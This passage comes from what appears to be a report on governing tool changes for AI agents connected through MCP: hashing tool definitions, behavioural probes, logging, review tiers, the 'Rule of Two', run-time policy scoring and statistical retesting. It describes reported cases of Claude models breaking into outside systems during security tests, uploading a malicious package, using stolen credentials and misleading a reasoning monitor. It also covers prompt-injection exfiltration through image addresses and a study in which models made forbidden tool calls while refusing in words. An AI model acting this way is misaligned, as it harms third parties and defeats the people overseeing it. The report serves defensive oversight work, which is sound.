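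The hash should cover the tool's name and input schema as well as its description, since a new input field can change what the agent sends to the supplier. The software should put these parts into a fixed order before hashing them, or a rearrangement will look like an edit. The July revision of MCP makes this easier because servers now return their lists in a consistent order, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

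Suppose the supplier changes the code so that look_up_order also returns the customer's phone number, but leaves the definition alone. The hash is still 41c7… because the definition's text is the same, and the agent may copy the number into a draft. *ToolContractGate* (2026) describes a worse case, in which a tool keeps its name, inputs and "read-only" label while the system behind it starts to write records. The retailer's read-only account would prevent this only if the order system enforces the restriction independently of the tool.

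*ToolContractGate* computes its hashes at start-up, so it misses later edits until the next restart. Checking before every call catches edits sooner but takes more computing, and the content can still change between the check and the call. A sensible compromise is to hash each new copy of the tool list before the scaffold passes it to the model. The model then receives only approved text, although the code that runs when it calls a tool remains unverified.

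### Checking what a tool does

To detect changed behaviour, someone has to call the tool and look at the response. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates this with test calls, called probes. When the operator approves a tool, the software sends it a range of valid inputs and stores the responses. Later it sends a random selection of the same inputs, removes details expected to vary, such as timestamps, and compares the new responses with the stored ones. If they differ too much, it refuses the tool.

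Chen and colleagues also used stored responses to follow 59 real tools on 16 servers for eleven weeks. They had pinned every server to an exact version, so an agent's operator would normally expect the tools to stay the same. Seven tools changed their responses anyway. Three were weather tools with legitimate content updates. A tool that recommends Amazon cloud documentation drifted until its responses had nothing in common with the original ones by the measure used. The last three changed after a reinstallation, because the pinned software allowed a range of versions for a package it relied on, and the format of error messages changed. The researchers found no sign of malice in any of the seven. The sample is small, but it shows that pinning a server to an exact version does not guarantee that its tools will keep behaving the same way.

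How many probes an operator needs depends on how often the changed tool behaves differently. If it does so on a fraction φ of inputs, the chance that m random probes include at least one such input is 1 − (1 − φ)^m. For a change that affects 5% of inputs, 32 probes have an 81% chance of detecting it and 64 have a 96% chance. If the change affects one input in a thousand, even 512 probes have a 40% chance. These figures assume that any difference in a response counts as a detection. Software that tolerates some variation misses more changes, and in one of the paper's tests a change affecting 5% of inputs went undetected on 14 of 22 tools.

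Chen and colleagues then tested whether such checks protect an agent. They gave it 16 tasks and replaced some of its tools with altered versions that had the same descriptions. Without checks, the agent received at least one wrong value in 15 of the 16 tasks. With up to 512 probes per tool, this fell to 9. The remaining errors came from two tools whose probes never reached the changed behaviour, so more of the same probes would not have helped. The benchmark scored every task as a success in all conditions, even when the agent had worked with wrong values. An operator who monitors only whether tasks succeed could therefore miss such a change.

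Probing also can't detect a tool that returns the right response but sends a copy of the data elsewhere. The stored responses are useful only if the tool was sound when the operator recorded them. Because each probe runs the tool, an operator should probe only read-only tools or an isolated test copy. The retailer could probe look_up_order with invented test orders, but should run draft_reply with a test mailbox.

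*MCPShield* (2026) instead uses a language model to compare an agent's earlier tool calls with its recent ones and rate the drift from 1 to 5. Its instructions reserve high scores for behaviour that conflicts with the tool's description or has risky side effects, since a change alone does not prove harm. This should produce fewer false alarms than an exact comparison, but it relies on the judgement of another model.

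### Comparing the methods

Hashes and behavioural checks work alongside three more common controls. Version pinning tells software to install one exact version of a package. This gives the operator control over code it runs itself, but a supplier's remote server has no package to pin. In Kraishan's data, 36% of version records list a remote address. Kraishan suggests that clients pin the host name of such servers and raise an alert if it changes, which would have revealed the 370 moves.

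An approved-server list restricts which servers users can connect, and some companies run a private registry for this purpose. A gateway is a program that all tool calls pass through, so it can apply rules to each call and record it. The July revision of MCP requires requests over the web to name the tool in a header. A gateway can therefore allow or refuse a tool without reading the request's content, and servers reject requests whose header and content don't match, according to Model Context Protocol (2026).

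| Method | What it detects or prevents | What it misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version pinning | New package versions that nobody has approved | Code on a supplier's server, live data, unpinned dependencies | Security fixes wait for approval |
| Approved-server list | Connections to unapproved servers | Later changes to an approved server | Reviewing every request for a new server |
| Description hash | Any edit to the text it covers | Changed behaviour behind the same text | Reviewing harmless edits |
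| Gateway | Calls that break a rule | Connections that bypass it, and what happens on the supplier's side | Running another system that handles sensitive data |
| Behavioural checks | Changed responses to test calls | Hidden side effects and untested inputs | Up to 512 calls per tool, and new stored responses after each legitimate update |

Hashing takes so little work that there is little reason not to use it for every tool. Behavioural checks make more sense for the few tools that are run by outsiders and have access to sensitive data. The retailer has only one such tool, look_up_order. None of the methods reliably detects a supplier that secretly copies data, so the operator also has to limit the data each tool receives.

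### Logging what the agent did

These checks will miss some changes, and the operator then needs logs to find out what the agent did in the meantime. A useful log entry contains the time, the user, the tool, its inputs and result, any human approval, and the number of the baseline in force. Without the baseline number, an investigator may know that the agent called look_up_order on 9 November but not which description of the tool the model had in its context. These logs also contain customers' data, so they need their own protection.

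MCP does not create such a record. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, Duraphe credits the July revision with letting companies decide centrally which agents can reach which systems, but criticises the protocol's lack of built-in standards for tracing and logging. Duraphe writes that many companies assume, until an incident makes them check, that they could reconstruct what an agent did and who authorised it.

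The July revision does standardise one part of tracing, so the criticism needs some qualification. A trace follows a request through several programs by attaching the same identifier at each step. Model Context Protocol now specifies the names of the fields that carry this identifier, so programs from different developers can recognise it. But sending a trace is optional, and the rule does not require anyone to store one. The protocol's official Ruby software, for example, passes the fields on unchanged and leaves recording to the operator, according to Model Context Protocol's *Server Context*. If the retailer's supplier ignores the identifier, the trace ends at the supplier's server.

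The same revision deprecated MCP's own logging feature. It will keep working for at least twelve months, but new software should instead use a program's ordinary error output or OpenTelemetry, a general standard for recording what software does. This is reasonable, since companies already use such systems for their other software, but an operator that adopts MCP and sets up nothing else may have no usable log.

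A trace also needs to show who the agent acted for. Kube Agentic Networking, a project for agents on the Kubernetes computing platform, has proposed passing on the identity of the user who delegated authority. NIST also has work on agent identity.

### When the record is wrong

A complete, up-to-date baseline can still be wrong about what the agent can reach. This happened in four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to retrieve hidden information from a target computer. According to the prompts, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Another company had built the misconfigured test environment, according to Anthropic's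 *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The tools had not changed in these cases, so a hash of their descriptions would have shown nothing unusual. The testers were mistaken about the network behind the tools. The sentence in the prompt described the intended setup but did not enforce it. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.

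Anthropic believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it also found that the models had acted recklessly and disregarded evidence that they were on the real internet. Whatever each factor contributed, a model's tendencies matter more when it can reach more than anyone thinks. The testers had chosen their safeguards for a closed environment, and the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released products. Even an accurate record of what an agent can reach does not guarantee safe behaviour, because the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access.

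The search for these incidents also shows the importance of logs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported the first three in July, after a search of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic thought the models could have reached the internet. This selection was incomplete, and it relied partly on Anthropic's beliefs about its own test environments, which were themselves in doubt. In August, Anthropic found more transcripts with internet access, including one that contained a fourth incident, from January. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs such as public network addresses, had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged, and found no other cases as serious.

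The model's own account was also unreliable. Mythos 5 repeatedly stated in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic later tested a monitor that reads models' reasoning, and it missed this incident because it accepted that claim. Records of network connections would have been better evidence, since they do not depend on what the model writes.

An audit should therefore test the limits in the baseline as well as read them. The retailer can use the agent's credentials to try to change a test order, send an email from the drafting account and connect to an outside website. All three attempts should fail. If any succeeds, the baseline is wrong, even if nobody has changed a tool since approval.

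## Deciding how much review a tool change needs

Operators need criteria that sort tool changes by risk and that a reviewer can apply in a few minutes. A full reassessment after every reworded description would take time away from riskier changes, but a reviewer who only glanced at each change could approve a payment tool without examining it closely.

### Five questions about a changed tool

A reviewer can sort most changes by asking these questions in order:

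1. Does the tool read, reason or act?
2. Is its environment narrow or general?
3. What is at stake if the agent uses it wrongly?
4. Can someone undo the action?
5. What does the tool allow in combination with the tools the agent already has?

An agent that can only read and reason may mislead its user, but as Stein points out, it can't act on the world itself. The reviewer should use a tool's credentials to judge whether it lets the agent act, because the tool's name or "read-only" label may be wrong. If a tool can do several things, the reviewer should judge it by its most powerful function.

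Stein considers general-purpose action tools, such as a web browser, the largest addition to an agent's action space. These tools also make the remaining questions harder to answer. Nobody can list everything an agent might do with a browser, so the reviewer has to assume the worst plausible use.

A tool that only sends cryptocurrency is narrow, but one mistake with it can be expensive, so operators need to assess a tool's stakes separately from its breadth. To sort thousands of tools by stakes, Stein used a US scale from 0 to 100 for how much the decisions in an occupation matter, and counted scores above 75 as high stakes. This scale is too coarse for a single agent, because a bakery and a hospital may use the same email tool with different stakes. An operator can instead ask how much money, how many people and what data a mistake would affect.

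Whether someone can undo an action depends partly on its consequences outside the system. An agent can easily move a meeting it booked for the wrong day, but it can't take back an email to a customer, and a mistaken sale may create legal obligations. It also depends on time, since a deleted file can be restored from a backup only if somebody notices the deletion before the backup expires.

The reviewer should ask about combinations of tools even if the other answers look harmless, since a read-only tool may supply information that a more powerful tool lacked.

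The answers can sort changes into three tiers. For a log-only change, the tool's owner updates the configuration baseline without needing anyone else's approval. In a light review, a second person checks the owner's answers and tries a few cases. A full review is a reassessment with tests, and the tool stays off until someone with authority over the agent approves it. A change needs a full review if the possible harm is serious or hard to undo, if the tool can act in a general environment, or if it completes a dangerous combination. A narrow tool that reads low-stakes material and completes no such combination needs only a log entry. Most other changes need a light review. One example is adding a tool that labels support tickets, since staff can easily remove the labels.

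### Singapore's framework

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) recommends a similar approach in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for organisations that deploy agents. The current version, 1.5, dates from May and incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies.

IMDA distinguishes an agent's action space from its autonomy. Action space, as IMDA defines it, also depends on the agent's permissions. Autonomy is how freely the agent can decide how to pursue a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans are involved. For example, one programming agent can search and read any file without asking, but cannot edit files or reach outside systems. Another can browse the web and edit files, but needs approval at every step. The first agent has more autonomy but a smaller action space.

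This distinction helps with tool changes because an operator can offset one with the other. For example, a retailer that gives its agent a refund tool can require a person to approve every refund. The danger arises if a manager removes the approval step after the agent has performed well for three months. Removing that step needs as much review as adding the tool without it would have needed.

IMDA lists tool modifications among the triggers for a change review, along with model updates, changes in the business context, unusual behaviour and new legal requirements. It sorts changes by risk. Minor changes, such as refinements to a prompt, can have a lighter review. Material changes, such as a new model or more autonomy, may need a full review, and critical changes that affect high-stakes decisions may require a new risk assessment immediately. None of the examples for these tiers is a tool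 modification, so an operator still needs something like the five questions to decide which tier applies. Treating all prompt refinements as minor is also risky, because one added sentence can change when an agent calls a payment tool.

Two companies in the framework use their own tiers. Dayos, which builds office automation software, uses an agent for its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored each type of request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits some of them afterwards. For another 30%, it diagnoses the problem but needs an engineer's approval to act. The agent isn't allowed to handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

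The pharmaceutical company MSD sorts its agents into five levels of agency. Agents at the lowest levels go through a lightweight process, those in the middle need an impact assessment, and those at the highest go to the company's technical architects for review and, where appropriate, testing. Neither company reports how many mistakes its tiers prevented. But Dayos's question about human review is worth adding to any assessment, because an approval step doesn't protect anyone if the approver has no time to read the requests.

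### The combination test

The best-known test for dangerous combinations comes from research on prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text an agent will read. A model receives the operator's instructions and a stranger's email as one sequence of text, and it may follow instructions in the email as if they came from the operator.

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named the combination that Errico and colleagues also warn about: private data, text from strangers, and a way to send information out. A single MCP server can have all three. One for the code-sharing site GitHub could read public comments from anyone, open private code, and publish proposed changes containing that code. The way to send information out is often easy to overlook. For example, an agent that can load an image from the web can send stolen data to whoever runs the website by putting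 it in the image's address.

Willison distrusts products that promise to filter out such attacks, because catching 95% of them is a poor result in web security. When researchers find an attack on a finished product, the vendor can usually fix it by closing the outward channel. But no vendor can do this for users who combine tools from different suppliers, so Willison advises them to avoid the combination altogether.

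In October 2025, Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turned this warning into a design rule, inspired partly by Willison and partly by a security policy for the Chromium browser. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It can process untrusted input.
- It can access sensitive systems or private data.
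- It can change state or communicate externally.

If a task needs all three, the agent requires supervision, either through human approval or through another reliable check.

Changing state means altering something outside the model, such as a file or an account balance. Including it extends the test beyond data theft to cases where a malicious email could trick an agent into deleting records or making a payment. Meta also allows an agent to switch between pairs of properties during a session. For example, it can search the web first, then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. A reviewer therefore needs to know which tools can be active in the same session, and in what order.

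Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, took up the rule in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (February 2026). The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum and interprets "action" broadly, including writing to the agent's own long-term memory and copying sensitive information to another store inside the organisation. An agent can therefore break the rule without any connection to the outside world.

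AEPD warns that the rule covers only cybersecurity. Data protection law also requires an agent to use accurate, current data and to receive only the data it needs, and it further limits automated actions involving children or special categories of data, such as health records. An agent could satisfy the rule and still send a patient's results to an old address. AEPD expects organisations to carry out a new risk management cycle when they start using an agent to process personal data. The same reasoning applies when a new tool changes which data the agent processes or how it uses them.

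The test misses harm that involves no attacker. Meta lists agents' own mistakes and excessive privileges among the problems the test does not solve. Google and several Singaporean agencies found such mistakes when they tested an agent that helped people apply for social assistance. According to IMDA, the agent often included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it treated all the information it had as required.

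The test also doesn't measure the size of the possible harm. It gives the same result for a tool that can refund five euros and one that can refund 50,000. Once an agent has all three properties under supervision, the test can't distinguish between further tools either, because adding them doesn't change the result. Reviewers have to use the questions about stakes and reversibility to make these distinctions.

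Human approval may also be a weaker safeguard than it looks. Meta acknowledges that users may confirm a warning without reading it. If a reviewer approves everything within two seconds, the agent is effectively unsupervised. IMDA suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or modify an agent's actions and how long they take to decide.

Finally, an agent can leak information through its ordinary replies. AEPD describes attackers who ask many innocent-looking questions and piece together confidential information from the answers. A chatbot that answers customers directly can leak data this way even if it has no tool for sending messages.

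### Three changes to the retail agent

The retailer's support agent from the previous section has two of the three properties, and it lacks the third only because staff send its drafts. Suppose the retailer is considering three new tools.

| Question | Second article search | Refund tool with a 200-euro cap | General web browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads, reasons or acts? | Reads | Acts | Reads and acts |
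| Environment | Narrow | Narrow | General |
| Stakes | A poor draft, which staff can correct | Up to 200 euros per refund | No clear upper limit |
| Can someone undo it? | Nothing to undo | Only with difficulty | Depends on the website |
| Combination | Nothing new | Lets the agent change state on its own | Adds untrusted text and a way to send data out |
| Tier | Log only | Full review | Full review |

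The second search covers the retailer's published product guides. The owner adds the tool to the baseline with its credentials and the hash of its definition, and the agent can start using it. The model may sometimes choose the wrong search tool because the two are similar, but staff will see the result before a customer does.

Two details could move this change to a higher tier. If the search account can also open unpublished documents, such as supplier price lists, confidential information may end up in a draft. If customers can comment on the guides, an attacker can leave instructions there that reach the agent in other people's conversations. At present, a malicious message reaches the agent only in the attacker's own conversation.

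*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) lists refunds among the typical actions of customer service agents, so the refund tool is a likely addition. Whether it also changes the agent's legal status is a separate question. For the internal review, it is enough that the tool pays out money and completes the combination. A customer could now message the agent and persuade it to make a payment without any staff member seeing it.

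The cap limits each refund but not the total. Suppose the agent handles 1,000 conversations a day and pays a wrong refund in 0.5% of them, each time at the 200-euro cap. The retailer loses 1,000 × 0.005 × 200 = 1,000 euros a day, or 30,000 euros if nobody notices for 30 days. A small sample may not reveal the problem quickly. A supervisor who reads 50 random conversations a day has about a 23% chance of seeing at least one of that day's five wrong refunds.

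The calculation also assumes that the errors are accidental. If customers find a message that reliably produces a refund and share it online, the error rate could be far higher. If the cap were the only limit, losses could reach 200,000 euros a day at one refund per conversation.

A full review should therefore set a limit on the daily total as well. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in one of IMDA's case studies, has a similar limit for its payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total bank transfer, and the system blocks any action outside the authorised limits.

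The retailer could also require approval for refunds above 50 euros. At the same error rate, mistaken refunds that nobody checks would cost at most 250 euros a day, plus any larger ones that staff approve. If one conversation in ten leads to a refund, staff would read at most 100 requests a day, which seems manageable.

The browser is harder to assess because it has no cap and no fixed list of actions. A web page could contain instructions to look up a customer's address and then open another page with that address in the link. If the agent complied, the data would leave the company even though staff approve every email. This risk is realistic, because IMDA reports that in the tests by Google and the Singaporean agencies, an agent sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when malicious chatbots told it to. If the browser also holds an employee's login for the order system, the agent can bypass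 the read-only account the retailer gave it.

The reviewer should ask what the browser is for. If staff want the agent to check deliveries, a tool that sends a parcel number to the courier and returns the status would suffice. Because that tool can contact only one company and send only one kind of data, a light review may be enough. If the agent needs to do research on the open web, the retailer could run the browser in a separate session with no customer data or stored logins, which is how Meta would set up a research assistant.

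### Changes approved in advance

Some changes are so frequent and similar that reviewing each one separately makes little sense. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a comparable problem in medical devices that contain AI. A manufacturer can include a predetermined change control plan in its first application to market a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes it covers without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The law firm considers this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time. The FDA issued its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, in August 2025.

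Such a plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. It describes the planned modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. The retailer could write a plan for article searches along the same lines:

1. Modifications: staff may add or replace a search of published articles if the retailer runs it and it needs no new credentials.
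2. Method: the owner checks who can edit the articles and runs 100 stored questions. The tool goes live only if the agent's drafts are at least as good as before.
3. Impact: a wrong article may lead to a poor draft. Staff can correct it, and the owner can switch the tool off within an hour.

A change that does not fit the plan goes through the normal review. The refund tool could have its own, much narrower plan, which might let a manager lower the cap but not raise it.

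The comparison with medical devices has limits. The FDA is independent of the manufacturer, whereas the retailer would be approving its own plan, so someone outside the team that runs the agent should at least sign it. A manufacturer also decides when to modify its device, but a supplier can rewrite a retailer's tool without asking. This kind of plan therefore works best for tools that the operator runs itself.

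Another difference is that the FDA's plans cover modifications to a device's AI software. A manufacturer that improves software for finding tumours can run the old and new versions on the same scans and compare the results. But a new tool can give an agent an ability that the old tests don't cover.

Approved changes can also combine to give an agent an ability that nobody approved. Suppose one plan lets the retailer's agent read attachments from customers and another lets it post delivery notes directly to couriers. Each looks minor to the people who wrote it. With both in place, an instruction hidden in an attachment could make the agent send a customer's details to someone outside the company. The operator should repeat the combination test on the whole agent after every change, including those it approved in advance. It could also give each plan an expiry date, so that someone has to review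 the accumulated changes from time to time.

### Limits on each action at run time

A review in advance has to anticipate what an agent might do, while a run-time limit applies when the agent is about to act and can take account of what has already happened in the conversation. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents: Policies on Paths* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, March 2026) proposes a general method for such limits.

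A path is the sequence of steps an agent has taken on a task, such as calling the model or using a tool, with the input and output of each. Before the next step, a program called the policy engine checks the proposed action against a set of policies. Each policy j is a function:

πⱼ(A, Pᵢ, s′, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

Here A is the agent, Pᵢ is its path so far, and s′ is the proposed action. Σ is a record that all the organisation's agents share, which might list the agents that have accessed confidential data. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must always give the same result, so that an auditor can reproduce the decision.

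The engine then combines the results into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

vᵢ = 1 − ∏ⱼ (1 − πⱼ)

Suppose the retailer's agent proposes a refund of 180 euros. A policy on refunds close to the cap returns 0.1, and a policy on customers who have recently had a refund returns 0.2. The combined score is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. The retailer might let actions below 0.2 proceed, ask a person about those from 0.2 to 0.6, including this refund, and block the rest.

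The formula treats the policies as independent, so it overstates the risk when two of them respond to the same fact. The score also rises with the number of policies. Twenty policies that each return 0.02 give a combined score of 0.33, although none would cause concern alone. Kaptein and colleagues recognise this problem and recommend running new policies without enforcement at first, to see which useful actions they would have stopped.

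Ordinary access control is a special case of this method. It scores an action 0 if the agent may use that type of action and 1 if it may not, regardless of what the agent did before. It can allow or forbid the browser, but it can't allow the browser only until the agent has opened a customer's order, as a policy based on the agent's path so far can. In one of the paper's examples, the engine records the highest sensitivity level of the data the agent has accessed. When the agent tries to send something out, the engine divides that level by the highest level possible to get the score. If order records are at level 3 of 4, opening an outside web page scores 0 before the agent looks up an order and 0.75 afterwards. This is a graduated form of the combination test, applied to each action rather than to the agent as a whole.

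Kaptein and colleagues also set a risk budget, B, for all of an organisation's agents together. The aim is to get as much useful work from its agents as possible while keeping the expected number of violations within B. If the aim were only to limit violations, an engine could meet it by blocking every task.

However, the budget counts only the score at the last step of each task, and the policy on outgoing data returns 0 for any step that sends nothing out. An agent that leaked an address halfway through and then saved a harmless draft could therefore add nothing to the total, unless another policy still registered the leak. An operator that uses this method should count the highest score among the steps the agent actually took.

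The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, and two of its three authors work for Kyvvu, which develops the software it presents as an example. That software treats its scores as measures of severity because nobody yet has enough labelled records to turn them into real probabilities. An agent that can run code may bypass the engine by contacting a service directly. If the organisation uses another company's agent and receives only its logs, the engine can report violations but can't prevent them. If the engine fails, the operator has to choose between stopping the agents and letting them run without checks. Kaptein and colleagues recommend stopping them wherever the law requires such controls.

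Run-time limits that operate outside the model hold even if the agent misunderstands its task or an attacker misleads it. OpenAI likewise advises companies to keep authorisation and policy controls effective "when agents are mistaken or misaligned". An instruction in the prompt can't guarantee this. For the refund tool, a daily limit in the payment system would protect the retailer better than another week of discussion before launch.

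But these limits depend on decisions someone must make in advance. If an engineer registers the browser as a search tool and not as a way to send data out, the policy on outgoing data will return 0 every time. IMDA recommends refusing any new action for which the organisation has no approval policy, which at least prevents agents from using a new tool before anyone has classified it. Only a reviewer can decide whether a narrower tool would do the same job.

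In Kaptein and colleagues' design, the engine stores a hash of the agent's definition, including its tool configuration, and checks it at the start of each task. An agent with an added tool therefore can't start until the operator registers the new version, which is a natural point to ask the five questions. MSD also combines the two approaches. According to IMDA, MSD is building run-time enforcement into its gateway and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until this is in place.

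### When review drives staff to unapproved tools

A common objection is that strict review makes agents less safe. If approval takes three weeks and connecting an MCP server takes five minutes, some employees will connect one without asking. The operator then has a tool with no owner, no baseline entry and no limits. The concern is plausible, since Blycha and colleagues believe most organisations already use unapproved agents.

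The objection is strongest against a process that treats all changes alike. With a log-only tier, an employee who wants another article search tool has little reason to avoid the process, because recording the tool takes a few minutes. Plans approved in advance help in the same way. But staff may be most eager for general-purpose tools such as browsers, which need the slowest review. An operator can reduce the temptation to bypass review by immediately offering a restricted version, such as a browser with no access to customer data, while it reviews the full one.

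GovTech, the Singaporean agency that builds the government's digital services, has tried something similar. According to IMDA, GovTech gave its developers two coding agents in October 2025, but at first allowed no MCP servers and only systems with lower levels of data access. This let developers start using the agents while GovTech set up central logging and a route to approved servers. The route originally required complicated software on each developer's machine, so GovTech simplified it by using the coding tools' built-in isolation and a managed gateway, where available. It is starting with a server for the design tool Figma and will add others according to demand and risk.

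GovTech changed the process because developers found it cumbersome, but it kept the list of approved servers. The published account gives no figures for unapproved tools before or after the change, so it doesn't show whether fewer developers went around the rules. An operator can find out more about its own staff by comparing connections in its network logs with its baselines. If the same unapproved tool keeps turning up, staff probably need it, and the operator should review that tool next. But company logs won't show an employee copying customer data into an agent on a personal phone, and a faster official process won't stop everyone from doing this.

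## Testing the agent again after a tool change

A full review of the retailer's refund tool has to include a test, because nobody can tell from the tool's description how often the agent will issue refunds it shouldn't. The test compares the agent with and without the refund tool, keeping the model version, instructions, existing permissions and tasks the same.

If an engineer adds the tool and rewrites the instructions on the same day, the test measures the combined effect of both changes. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) has this limitation, because each of the three scaffolds it tested had its own internal prompts. A combined result may be enough to decide whether to launch. To find the cause of a problem, the retailer would also have to test the new instructions with the old tools.

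### What to run and what to score

The retailer already has 100 stored questions for its agent. None of them involves a refund, so the agent could pass them all and still pay anyone who claims to be a manager. Old tests can reveal damage to old abilities, but they give the agent no reason to use a new one. The retest therefore needs three groups of tasks:

1. Old tasks, to check that the agent still answers them well and makes no refunds while doing so.
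2. Refund requests, some valid and some that the agent should refuse, for example because the return period has ended.
3. Attacks, such as a customer who asks for two refunds of 150 euros to get round the 200-euro cap, or for a refund on someone else's order.

The agent attempts every task several times with each tool set. The runs alternate between the two sets so that a supplier's update halfway through affects both. The old version can't pay refunds, so it should respond to a valid refund request by drafting a reply that refers the customer to staff.

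Each run gets three scores: whether the agent completed the task, whether it attempted or completed a harmful action, and whether it combined tools in an unexpected way. For the last score, software can record which tool results the agent used in later requests. The retailer expects refund amounts to come from look_up_order, so if an amount came from a help article about late parcels, a person should read that run. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends checking properties that should hold however the agent reaches its result. One such property is that the total refunded on an order never exceeds its price.

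One attempt per task is not enough, because an agent's behaviour varies from run to run. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents 60,000 times on 500 software faults in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. Over ten passes through the tasks with nothing changed, an agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The variation remained even with the temperature, which controls randomness in the model's output, set to zero. One agent solved 34.4% of the faults on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and 15.5% all five times. For a payment tool, the retailer should care about any wrong refund in any run, even if the agent usually gets that case right.

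### How many runs the refund tool needs

Suppose the agent makes no wrong refunds in n independent runs. If its true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 runs, the bound is about 1%. To show that the failure rate is below 0.5%, the retailer needs about 600 runs without a failure, or about 950 if there is one wrong refund. An agent that errs once in a thousand runs meets that standard, but it still has a 45% chance of at least one failure in 600 runs.

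A rate of 0.5% cost the retailer 1,000 euros a day in the earlier example, so a daily limit is still needed even after 600 runs without a failure.

Checking whether the old work has suffered takes a different calculation. Suppose 5% of the agent's drafts were wrong before the change and the retailer wants to detect a rise to 10%. The usual formula for comparing two proportions is:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

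Here p₁ is 0.05, p₂ is 0.10 and p̄ is their average, 0.075. The 1.96 corresponds to two-sided significance at 5%, which is the chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which is the chance of detecting the rise if it is real. The formula gives about 435 runs per tool set, or 870 in total. Detecting a smaller rise would take far more runs.

Both calculations assume that the runs are independent, that the test conversations resemble real ones, and that the scorer makes no mistakes. If the scorer misses one wrong refund in five, the 0.5% bound becomes about 0.6%. The retailer should also report attacks separately, since their share of the test doesn't indicate how often real customers will attack.

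The number of runs in which the agent used the new tool matters too. If it used the refund tool in only 60 of the 600 runs, the upper bound on its error rate when using that tool is nearly 5%.

### Repeated runs are weaker evidence

An agent that handles a refund request correctly once will probably do so again, so ten attempts at the same request are not ten independent runs. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) measured this with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks. On GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.77 depending on the model and the difficulty.

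Their variance formula implies that, with T attempts at each task, the equivalent number of independent runs is the total number of runs divided by 1 + (T − 1) × ICC, where ICC is the intraclass correlation. The table applies this adjustment to 600 runs without a wrong refund.

| Scenarios and attempts | Upper bound if ICC = 0.30 | Upper bound if ICC = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|
| 600 scenarios, 1 attempt each | 0.5% | 0.5% |
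| 120 scenarios, 5 attempts each | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| 60 scenarios, 10 attempts each | 1.8% | 3.9% |

These bounds are rough because the correlations come from correct answers to research questions, and rare payment errors may behave differently. But they clearly favor adding tasks before adding attempts, which is also how Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spending a fixed budget. They consider a high correlation good because it means the agent is consistent. For the retailer, it also means the agent could issue a wrong refund every time a customer sends a message that the test left out.

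Comparing the tool sets also takes more runs when attempts at the same scenario are correlated. With five attempts per scenario and a correlation of 0.30, the number of runs needed per tool set rises from 435 to about 960. Using the same scenarios for both sets offsets some of this increase if the retailer analyses the results in pairs.

### Refusing in words and acting anyway

Asking the agent whether it would pay a suspicious refund may not be a reliable substitute for testing it. The best-known evidence comes from *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, February 2026), which tested six models with simulated tools in six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios meant to make the model do something forbidden, such as exporting patient records. With legitimate requests added as a control, the study had 17,420 usable runs.

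Each scenario ran with three versions of the instructions. One was neutral, one told the model to check that an action was authorised, and one told it to call tools proactively. The table shows the share of runs in which the model attempted no forbidden call.

| Model | Neutral | Safety instructions | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
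| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

All six models sometimes refused in their final message after making the forbidden tool call. This happened 219 times even with the safety instructions. The worst case was GPT-5.2 when it was encouraged to use tools. It made a forbidden call in 211 of the 266 runs where it refused in its text.

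Much of Claude's lead came from avoiding tools. With neutral instructions, it called none in 74% of runs. For every model, only 11% to 24% of the runs with at least one call had no forbidden calls. DeepSeek oddly improved when encouraged to use tools, but this was also mostly because it made fewer calls. If a retest doesn't measure how often the agent uses its tools, testers could mistake this avoidance for good judgement.

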